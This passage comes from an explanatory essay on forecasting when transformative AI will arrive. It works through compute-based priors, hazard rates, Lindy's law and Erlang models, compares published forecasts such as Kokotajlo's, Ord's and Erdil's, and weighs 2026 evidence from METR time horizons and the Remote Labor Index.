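If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the two priors give nearly the same probabilities for the 2030s. Their probabilities differ for the 2040s, because by then the first forecaster has few untested amounts of compute left and expects one of them to be enough, while the second has even more reason to think the requirement is far beyond what has been tried.

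### How the shape of the prior decides how much failure teaches

The difference comes from each forecaster's beliefs about large amounts of compute. Under a flat prior with a known end, the rate per order of magnitude rises with every failure until the end of the range, then falls to zero. Under a long-tailed prior like B, the rate keeps falling.

A bell curve makes the rate rise even faster. Barnett's estimate is 10³², give or take three orders of magnitude. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since the largest run of 2023, reaching 10²⁹ by the start of 2027, the next tenfold increase has about an 11 percent chance of being enough. If four such increases fail, the fifth has a 32 percent chance. After a disappointing decade, a forecaster who believed this curve literally would expect success at any moment. Barnett's published hazard rate still falls after the early 2030s, presumably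 because he also allowed for slower growth, delays and errors in the model.

Two people who give the same odds for the next order of magnitude and watch the same four years can still reach quite different forecasts if one holds her view more firmly. Suppose someone starts at the same rate as prior B, 1/6, but with v at 10 instead of 1. Four failures lower her rate only to 1/6.4, and her chance of transformative AI in 2031–2040, if it hasn't arrived before then, is 37 percent instead of 23.

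Davidson notes that his framework can't express a prior like A, because it leaves out any knowledge of an end-point. Cotra thought the evolution anchor gave her a rough end-point, but it isn't a tight limit, so there is a decent case for mixing the two shapes. Davidson mixed several rules, lowering the weight on those that had given AGI a higher chance of arriving by now. Someone who starts with even weights on A and B would have about 56 percent on A after four failures, because A gave a lower chance of success. The resulting hazard rate for 2031 would be 2.7 percent, and the chance of success in 2041–2050, if it hasn't happened before then, would be about 27 percent.

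Both examples ignore the link between funding and results, so they probably understate the chance of transformative AI in the 2030s. If the threshold is just out of reach in 2030, revenue should pay for faster growth in compute. Suppose that, under prior A, compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year whenever the threshold is within the next four orders of magnitude. The chance that transformative AI arrives in 2031–2040, given that it hasn't arrived earlier, then rises from 25 percent to 33 percent.

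### Common mistakes

Many people spread their probability over calendar years even though their reasons are about compute. Under prior A, the chance of arrival by the end of 2040 is 43.75 percent. Someone who divides that evenly over the 14 years gets 3.1 percent for each. This gives her 12.5 percent by the end of 2030, where her beliefs about compute imply 25, and 31 percent for 2031–2040, where they imply 19. If 2030 passes without success, she will give the following decade a 36 percent chance instead of 25. Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036, 4 percent based on calendar years and 15 percent based on compute, differ largely for the same reason.

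It is also easy to count the slowdown twice. The 2.5 percent for 2031 already reflects slower growth. A forecaster who remembers the chip shortage and multiplies that figure by 0.3 again gets 0.75 percent. If she does this every year, her chance for 2031–2040 falls from 25 percent to about 8 percent. A less obvious mistake is to cut the growth of effective compute to 0.3 and then cut it again for slower algorithms, when the 0.3 already includes them. Evidence from past failure can also be counted twice. Prior B's rate of 1/10 already takes account of four years without success, so the lack of success so far is no reason to lower it further. News that capabilities had fallen behind the inputs would be a reason to lower it, because neither prior already includes that evidence.

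The remaining mistake is to leave out the chance that no amount of compute suffices. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled its probabilities so that transformative AI always arrived by 2100. On its present figures, that scaling would raise the chance of arrival by 2030 only from 57 percent to 63 percent. But it would raise the chance of arrival in 2051–2100, if it hasn't arrived by 2050, from 40 percent to 100 percent. Under prior A, spreading the full 100 percent over the 12 orders of magnitude raises the chance of arrival in 2031–2040, if it hasn't arrived by 2030, from 25 percent to 37.5 percent. By 2050 the hazard rate would be 13 percent a year instead of under 5 percent, and the forecaster would be certain of success by 2057, even though scaling had failed every year for three decades.

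## Adding routes that do not depend on current scaling

If current scaling stalls, transformative AI will have to come from some other method. The forecaster in the earlier worked example gave this a 20 percent chance in 2031–2040, and that guess determined how far a stall lowered her odds. To improve the guess, she has to estimate how soon researchers might find a new paradigm, meaning a method different enough that it could succeed where current scaling stalls. She also has to decide whether a stall would make that discovery less likely.

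### How soon a new paradigm might come

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI could come within a few years even if language models can never become AGI. He is answering people who believe language models can't get there and conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about.

He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. One way to derive it is to suppose that 2026 is a random moment in the reign of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. There is then a 25 percent chance that the reign is at least three-quarters over. It has lasted nine years, so in that case its full length is at most twelve years, with at most three to go. In general, if a method has lasted t years, the chance that something equally important comes along within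 the next x years is

x ÷ (t + x)

With t at 9, that gives 25 percent within three years, 50 percent within nine and 53 percent within ten. The result depends heavily on how much of the current approach researchers would have to replace.

| Last advance of the size needed | Year | Another within 3 years | Another within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16% | 38% |
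| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network | 1967 | 5% | 14% |

Alexander uses only the first two rows. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Two of the best-known critics of language models hold similar views. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from language models, and Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

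The law can be badly wrong in a particular case. Alexander's own list has no landmarks between 1967 and 2010. In 1976, when the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, the law would also have given a 53 percent chance of a new landmark within ten years, but the next one came 34 years later. Alexander thinks the law's estimate is too low today because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them.

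At a stall in 2030, the transformer would be 13 years old, not nine, which lowers the chance of a new paradigm in the following ten years to 43 percent. For transformative AI, somebody would then have to develop the paradigm and train large systems with it, and it would have to be good enough. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander says that most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done, so three years might be enough next time. The paradigm would then have to appear by the end of 2037 to produce transformative AI by the end of 2040. The chance that it appears by then is 35 percent.

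Whether it would be good enough is harder to judge. If scaling has stalled, then deep learning and the transformer were both revolutionary and both fell short. Giving the next paradigm a one-in-three chance brings the estimate for 2031–2040 down to about 12 percent. A more generous forecaster, who allows no delay and gives it even odds, gets 22 percent. (Both figures leave out the chance that a second new paradigm arrives in the same decade.)

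### Whether companies could simply switch methods

Alexander also argues that a stall would be very short. AI companies don't pursue radical alternatives now because extra compute still improves language models. If that stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried proposals they already had. Scaling would then resume where it had left off.

Recent history gives this some support. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that companies had changed methods twice in a few years. A model pretrained on human text can, at best, match what people can write. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which doesn't need a human to judge each answer, followed in 2024. Demski compares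 the work to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. Researchers don't need a theory of intelligence if they can keep fixing each shortcoming they find.

This is a good reason to think a stall unlikely, but a much weaker reason to expect a quick recovery from one. By the time a stall is clear, companies have presumably tried most of the existing proposals. A forecaster who finds Demski's argument convincing should lower her 35 percent probability of a stall. If she also raises her odds of recovery for the same reason, she counts the argument twice. The exception is a stall that has only just begun, because companies haven't had time to try many of the proposals.

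Demski's opponent in the debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, believes that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that people have found few of them. Evolution found them through an enormous search. He distrusts claims that AI needs "just" one more ingredient, such as memory or learning through self-play, because a useful version of an ingredient can be much weaker than the most powerful version. For example, a program that improves at a board game by playing against itself gets much less from self-play than a child does.

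Later events have weakened some of his evidence. In 2025 he cited AI's poor performance on novel and creative tasks, and Demski agreed, reporting that models' attempts to prove new theorems usually had a basic error hidden in them. In a survey that year, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI settled one of those problems.

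Benson-Tilsen's other main point, that models need far more data than people do, has held up better, though Demski had a partial answer. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers trained transformers on about as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, the models reached the level of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

### Cheap compute as a reason for optimism

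In a 2025 online discussion, two researchers argued about what would follow if language models failed. They were discussing an essay by Steven Byrnes, who expects more brain-like AI to replace language models. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, said that the success of language models was the only reason anyone had very short timelines. If they fizzled, he saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm. Many people seemed to expect AGI in a decade or so even after a fizzle, which he called "a cached belief", meaning one that people keep repeating after the reasons for it have gone.

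Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that one reason to expect AGI in the coming decade didn't depend on language models. Training a system with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, which he put at 3 × 10²³ calculations, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If AGI becomes possible around when researchers can afford many experiments on that scale, the coming decade is a likely time for it. He didn't think such reasons could justify putting the chance of AGI within ten years much above 25 percent. If progress fizzled, he would put it at about 20 percent, depending on how it fizzled.

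Wyeth asked why the relevant amount of computation should be that of one lifetime and not something closer to that of evolution. Greenblatt gave the larger amount some weight, but less than the lifetime amount, because evolution seems so wasteful. By the end of the exchange, it wasn't clear that they disagreed.

Greenblatt's figure is about the lowest defensible estimate. Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10²⁸ calculations, roughly 30,000 times his figure, presumably because she assumed that AI would learn less efficiently than a brain. At Greenblatt's prices, one training run of that size would cost about $7 billion, falling to about $1 billion after five years. A large company could afford a few such runs but not thousands, and his argument depends on researchers being able to try many approaches.

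Both sides have since become more optimistic about language models. Wyeth lost a bet with Kokotajlo in 2026 and now considers very short timelines more likely than not. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering) puts the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15. Neither change is a reason to raise the odds of success after a stall. If anything, because language models now look better, their failure would be more surprising and would more strongly suggest that something important was missing.

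### Forecasts with most of their probability decades away

A stall would only slightly change Benson-Tilsen's forecast. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45 percent chance of arriving in the 45 years after that, with a median of around 2075. He defines AGI as a system that could reshape the world by working things out for itself, as humanity has. If a stall ruled out AGI in the first period, the probability for the following 45 years would rise from 42.5 percent to about 45.5 percent, using the midpoint of each range. A forecaster who had put 40 percent on the next four years would have much more probability to redistribute after a stall.

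He also answered Shulman's argument that the odds are high now because the inputs are growing so fast. He said the argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing. In his view, progress depends on a small number of people having deep ideas about intelligence, often one after another, and the number of such people hasn't grown much. Many new AI researchers work on the same things as each other.

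Benson-Tilsen suggested that if he built a model, he might start with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. Suppose the necessary kind of idea turns up at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of having a new paradigm within ten years is then 63 percent (1 − e⁻¹) if it needs one idea, 26 percent (1 − 2e⁻¹) if it needs two, and 8 percent if it needs three.

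With three ideas missing, the hazard rate rises over time. If the first decade passes without success, the chance for the second is 26 percent, more than three times the chance for the first, because researchers will probably have found one or two of the ideas by then. Under Lindy's law, the odds instead fall with each year that passes without success. An Erlang distribution, which produces the rising rate, fits if researchers keep making progress that outsiders can't see, whereas Lindy's law fits if failure is mainly evidence that the problem is harder than it looked.

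Ege Erdil's long timelines rest less on missing ideas. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put his median for automating all remote work about 20 years away, with a 30 percent chance within ten. Those figures imply a nearly constant hazard rate, since if the first decade passes without success, the chance in the second is 29 percent (20 of the remaining 70 percentage points). His median isn't very stable, though. He had said 40 years in 2023, and he said about 30 in a podcast comparing his timelines with Barnett's, recorded around the same time as the article.

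Erdil starts by estimating that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and he takes that as the revenue AI would earn by automating it. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if its growth never slowed. But fast-growing industries slow down. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more since 2000. Erdil therefore expects the growth rate to fall by about 30 percent with each doubling of revenue.

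The slowdown hasn't come yet. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion a year, which is 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, Nvidia would get there in 2032, as on Erdil's fastest path. If the growth rate starts falling by 30 percent per doubling now, Nvidia would get there around 2040. So his method now gives a date about five years earlier than his median estimate from 2025.

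His other main reason is that AI has improved much faster at mathematics and programming than at the ordinary competence most jobs require, such as making a plan and changing it when things go wrong. That competence evolved over a far longer period, so it should be harder to reproduce. In the podcast he gives the example of Anthropic's Claude playing *Pokémon*. The model was trained on many guides to the game but still took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't change his view much, because mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy. The growth of METR's time horizons should count more heavily against his view, at least for software work.

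Part of Erdil's forecast would still hold if current scaling stalled. He calculates that if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This doesn't depend on language models improving as expected, but spending that much is hard to imagine unless AI is already earning a great deal.

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups. Scaling maximalists expect more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates accept deep learning as a foundation but think it needs major new ideas. The optimists among them expect those ideas in the 2030s or 2040s, and the skeptics in the 2050s or later. LeCun, whom they put in this group, has said that human-level AI will take several years "if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Economic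 skeptics may agree with either group about the technology, but they don't expect the economy to change until the 2040s or later.

The maximalists and the paradigm shift advocates disagree about which method will work, whereas the economic skeptics' doubts apply to any method. It would therefore be a mistake to give each group a third of the probability and average their dates. AI counts as transformative only once it has changed the world, so a forecaster who accepts the skeptics' doubts should add a delay to every route. The length of that delay is very uncertain, since American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive with electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

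### What would survive a stall

If scaling stalled, researchers would still have much that earlier researchers lacked. The chips would still work, and if companies wanted fewer of them, university researchers could rent them cheaply. Many more people would know how to train large models. The models would still write code and run experiments, even if they never got much better, and Greenblatt expects that a new paradigm could build on them.

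Money and confidence are more fragile. Investors who had lost a fortune on one promise of AGI might not fund another for some time, and talented people might move to other fields. AI has been through at least two such periods, known as AI winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. Sarma and colleagues think another is plausible. Of the possible causes they name, only a technical plateau would be a stall; the others are compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation.

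The history of AI winters suggests that useful ideas can survive them, but that progress may be slow. Both winters fall within the 43-year gap in Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, became widely known in 1986, just before the second winter, and researchers were still using it when deep learning took off. It's hard to say how much the winter delayed progress, because computers were probably too slow for deep learning during most of those years anyway, an obstacle that wouldn't apply after 2030.

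Funding would also fall from a much higher level. The largest project of the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), a database of common knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology companies now spend more than a hundred times that on AI infrastructure every year. After a 90 percent cut, they would still spend over ten times as much each year as Cyc received in that whole decade. It is unclear how much of this would go to new ideas rather than to running existing products.

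### Why several failures may count as one

AI companies use similar chips, train transformers on much of the same text and hire from one another, so their failures would tend to have the same causes. A forecaster who treats each company's failure as independent evidence will update too much.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that any one approach has a 50 percent chance of working by 2030, or hard, so that none will work by then. Five companies try and all fail. If they tried five unrelated approaches, all five would fail only 1 time in 32 when AGI is easy, so she should now be 97 percent sure that it's hard. If they all followed the same recipe, they would all fail half the time when AGI is easy, so she should be only 67 percent sure. If the chance of AGI in the 2030s is 60 percent when it's easy and 5 percent when it's hard, her forecast for the decade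 should be about 7 percent after five unrelated approaches fail, but 23 percent after five attempts at the same recipe fail.

Real companies are somewhere in between, and it helps to look at what failed. Several rivals to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, have matched it without clearly beating it. This may be because all of these designs share a limit, perhaps the training data. If so, the failure of another such design would be weak evidence about methods that learn from something other than text. If systems with different designs, data and training methods all fell short on the same kind of task, that would be much stronger evidence that AGI is hard.

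### Putting the routes together

A forecaster must also account for these shared causes when she combines scaling with other methods. If scaling stalls because intelligence takes many ideas that nobody has, a new paradigm will need those ideas too. So she can't estimate the overall chance of a new paradigm and use it unchanged for the case where scaling has failed.

A better approach starts with the shared cause, which in the example below is the number of ideas that a new paradigm would need. The example assumes that researchers find one such idea every ten years on average. The more ideas intelligence requires, the more likely scaling is to stall. The probabilities in the two middle columns are invented, and the last column uses the Erlang figures.

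| Ideas needed | Probability today | Chance that scaling stalls | Chance of a new paradigm in 2031–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 10% | 63% |
| Two | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| Three | 30% | 60% | 8% |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the new paradigm would produce transformative AI as soon as it was complete. Averaged over today's probabilities for how many ideas are missing, the chance of a new paradigm in the 2030s is 32 percent, and the chance of a stall is 35 percent, as in the earlier worked example. A stall would be evidence that more ideas are missing. It would lower the probability that only one is needed from 30 percent to 9 percent and raise the probability that three are needed from 30 percent to 51 percent. With these updated probabilities, the chance of a new paradigm in the 2030s falls to 20 percent.

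A forecaster who treated the routes as independent would have kept the 32 percent. Her forecast today for 2031–2040 would be only slightly too high, at 31 percent instead of 27, because the 32 percent is wrong in only one of the possible outcomes. After the stall, her error would be much larger, with a forecast of 32 percent instead of 20.

Once a forecaster has assumed an outcome for current scaling, she can usually treat the routes as independent. Suppose scaling still works in 2030 and has a 75 percent chance of producing transformative AI in the following decade, while other methods have a 20 percent chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25 × 0.80, or 80 percent. Adding the two figures would give 95 percent, which is too high because it counts twice the cases where both succeed.

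After a stall, the chance of transformative AI depends heavily on how fast new ideas arrive. If lost funding halves the rate, the chance for the 2030s falls from 20 percent to 8. It falls by more than half because most of the remaining cases need at least two ideas. If cheap chips, more researchers and help from existing AI double the rate, the chance rises to 48 percent. A forecaster who is unsure which will happen should average over the two, but she shouldn't treat the rate as independent of the stall, because a failure bad enough to convince her that three ideas are missing would probably frighten investors too.

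In this example, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the chance that it arrives in 2041–2050 rises to 35 percent, because researchers will probably have some of the missing ideas by then. Much of that increase comes from assuming that three ideas are always enough. If she moves half of the probability for needing three ideas to needing ten, the chance after a stall is 18 percent for the 2030s and, if transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2040, 26 percent for the 2040s. The forecast for the 2040s therefore depends a good deal on how much probability she gives to a very long list of missing ideas, and a stall in 2030 would be weak evidence about whether three are missing or ten.

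## Checking the forecast against published ones and revising it on new evidence

A forecaster who has estimated the inputs, the required compute and the other routes to transformative AI has a probability of its arrival for each future year. She can compare these probabilities with published forecasts, but most of those give only a median date or a range, so she should first convert each one into hazard rates.

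### Recovering hazard rates from a published forecast

The conversion needs two dates and the probability of arrival by each. If S₁ is the chance that the AI still hasn't arrived by the first date, S₂ is the same chance for the second date, and n years separate them, then

average yearly rate = 1 − (S₂ ÷ S₁)^(1/n)

Kokotajlo's shares by presidential term in *Broad Timelines* imply a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 49 percent in the next and 35 percent in the one after, each assuming no earlier arrival. But more than a year of the current term had already passed, so the 28 percent covers less than three years. The equivalent yearly rates are about 11, 15 and 10 percent, which rise and fall more gently than the figures per term.

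Four-year blocks can also hide a peak. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. If it fell in the middle of that year, his rate was about 22 percent a year from January 2029 until then, and about 11 percent for the rest of the term. So his rate starts to fall around 2030, though the blocks make it look like 2033. (The hazard rate always peaks later than the graph of the forecast does. His most likely single year was 2028, but at the top of the curve the share for each year is level while the chance that the AI is still to come keeps shrinking, so one divided by the other is still rising.)

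Ord's own forecast has a different shape. He gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance within five years, a median of 2038 and a 90 percent chance within a century. That works out at about 4 percent a year until 2031, 6 percent from then until 2038, and 2 percent afterwards. His rate rises after 2030 and might peak some years before 2038, but there are too few figures to tell when. The 2 percent is an average over almost ninety years, so the rate in the 2040s is probably higher.

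Todd's scenarios at 80,000 Hours were roughly 40 percent fast, 30 percent medium and 30 percent everything else. If the fast scenario fails, the medium one has 30 of the remaining 60 points, or 50 percent. The change in his yearly rate depends on when the fast scenario ends, which he leaves vague. If it ends with 2029, the rate falls from about 15 percent to 11. If it ends a year later, the rate rises from 11 percent to 13. The 25-point swings he warns about need not change the medium scenario's 50 percent chance. If the fast scenario dropped to 20 percent and the other two gained equally, the medium one would still have a 50 percent chance after the fast one failed.

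| Forecaster | Before about 2030 | Early to mid-2030s | Later | When the rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 11%, then 22% | 10–11% | 6% after 2037 | Around 2030 |
| Todd | 11–15% | 11–13% | Not given | Around 2030, if at all |
| Ord | 4% | 6% | 2% after 2038 | By 2038 |

Kokotajlo, Ord and Todd are forecasting different milestones. Kokotajlo's is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's is AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Todd's is AI that can cause transformative effects. If Ord's milestone came two years after Kokotajlo's, restating Kokotajlo's forecast in terms of Ord's milestone would move its peak from about 2030 to 2032. Two people using different milestones could then disagree about whether the arrival rate falls in 2031, even if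 they agreed completely about the technology.

The forecasts also assume different conditions. Todd's percentages leave out major pauses, so anyone who wants an unconditional date has to add that risk, along with the risks of wars and crashes. The risk of war is too large to ignore. Todd notes that in February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030.

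Metaculus also has a widely quoted estimate for AGI. *Broad Timelines* reproduces an 80,000 Hours chart showing that, over five years, the average forecast went from about 50 years away to about five. The expected date therefore moved about 40 years earlier.

The hazard rate of a pooled forecast like this one can fall even if nobody in the pool expects a fall. In the 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, the medians were 4, 13 and 40 years. If each forecast had a constant hazard rate, their average would give 7.6 percent for the first year. After ten years without success, it would give 4.6 percent for the next year, because the 4-year forecast would then have 11 percent of the weight and the 40-year forecast 52 percent. Ord rightly thinks a mixture of these three forecasts would be a decent choice, but its hazard rate falls because the forecasters disagree, so the fall doesn't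 add support to the argument that compute growth will slow.

### How one group's forecast moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months and gives reasons. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything moved about a year and a half earlier.

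The main reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling more often than every 5.5 months, the rate both had assumed. Given METR's revised method and results from newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Coding agents were also selling very well. By early February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers at AI companies, whose views the forecasters respect, also kept predicting automated AI research even sooner. The forecasters gave this a little weight. They reasoned, sensibly, that if nobody at the companies had expected it by 2029, that would have been a good reason for doubt.

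Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a steady trend, this removes about 1.6 doublings, or a bit over six months at one doubling every four months. So perhaps a third of his shift came from this lower requirement, which was not based on a new measurement.

The bigger revision came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate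 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's probabilities by presidential term are therefore out of date, since he had given much the same milestone a 28 percent chance of arriving by January 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then projected the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Continuing the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July to September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. Running the full model and keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold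 speed-up gave February 2027.

The February date is the weakest of these. If a model gave an event less than a 4 percent chance and it happened, the model may well be wrong. Keeping only the few simulations that matched the outcome doesn't fix the model, because they may have matched for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

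The other dates agree fairly well, but they all draw heavily on data from Anthropic, much of it in METR's redacted report. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one skeptic said the report was "missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

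Self-reports are especially unreliable. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had said a few months earlier. If progress has sped up only 1.7-fold, either they are exaggerating or most of the extra work isn't what limits progress, and probably both are true.

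METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned models. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This is a better design than asking people how productive they feel. But the pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and it compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

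The blogger thezvi took the report seriously but revised his forecast less than others did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and says he would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that many people who revised their forecasts seem to be responding to evidence they should have used months earlier.

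A forecaster who uses all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way her forecast will move next. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all moved its dates earlier, which could suggest that it updates too slowly. But three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and Kokotajlo's dates had moved later before that, so this is only weak evidence.

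If the forecast dates move later, the forecasts will probably also become less precise. The AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data would make the forecast more certain. It replied that it should on average, but that the forecasters might become less confident if timelines came to look longer. Compute and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed spans many more years.

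### The evidence from 2026

A forecaster revising her odds of a stall should ask whether each result would have occurred even in a stall. Many of the most impressive results of 2026 fit Todd's long scenario, in which AI masters only clearly defined tasks, about as well as they fit one in which current scaling succeeds.

thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Todd writes at 80,000 Hours that in August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. Models had mastered it by September 2026, about four years earlier than he expected. But a computer can check a proof, and Todd's case for a stall already grants that AI will do well on tasks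 that can be checked this way. These results should mostly change the minds of people who thought AI would stall because it couldn't have original ideas.

Revenue is stronger evidence because customers buy AI for ordinary work. If it kept growing threefold a year, the current $100 billion would become $10 trillion around 2030. Todd's order-of-magnitude guess is that AI earning that much could do most remote work; $1 trillion seemed too low to him and $100 trillion too high. But if AI progress stalled, revenue could keep rising for a few years as more businesses adopted existing AI.

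The Remote Labor Index is probably the best single measure of progress on real work. It gives AI agents actual paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. A stall at 10 percent would not have been very surprising. However, the index doesn't test an agent's ability to find out what people want, which is a large part of office work, because freelance clients say what they want.

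METR's time horizons depend heavily on the success rate required. The best models complete tasks of more than 16 hours half the time, but at 80 percent reliability Todd puts the limit at about three hours. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or more than five hours. The actual figure is lower, perhaps because models fail at some kinds of task regardless of length. If the 80 percent horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a month of work in 2028.

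*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on the longer and more open-ended tasks METR has since added. Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of AI research, so the models' failure to do it counts against the most optimistic dates for research feedback.

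Epoch AI found something similar when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges the time-horizon forecasts most directly, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, at 80 percent success, the models could do internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the models' general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October.

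Redwood Research had earlier put the gap between METR's tasks and typical internal tasks at only two- or threefold, and saw no sign that it was growing quickly. Part of the difference is that Naam measures at 80 percent success and Redwood at about 50 percent. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50 percent horizon must be around two hours, many times the 16 minutes. METR also times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. Employees also sometimes give an AI tasks that are vague or impossible, though Naam tries to correct for that.

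A large gap means that AI has further to go than the METR chart suggests, but it doesn't mean that progress has stopped. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take under two years if internal horizons double every four months and almost six years if they double every 14. So Naam's claim that internal horizons are growing slowly matters more than his claim that they are short. The claim of slow growth rests on about four months of data from one company, but over a slightly longer period that company's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

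Erdil's example of Claude stuck in a *Pokémon* cave is also out of date. Todd reports that Fable 5 has since finished a *Pokémon* game in 50 hours, around human level, using only what it could see on the screen.

### Updating the worked example

The forecaster in the earlier worked example gave early success 40 percent, slower success 25 percent and a stall 35 percent. Suppose she chose those numbers before seeing any results from 2026. She now asks how likely the 2026 results would have been under each outcome.

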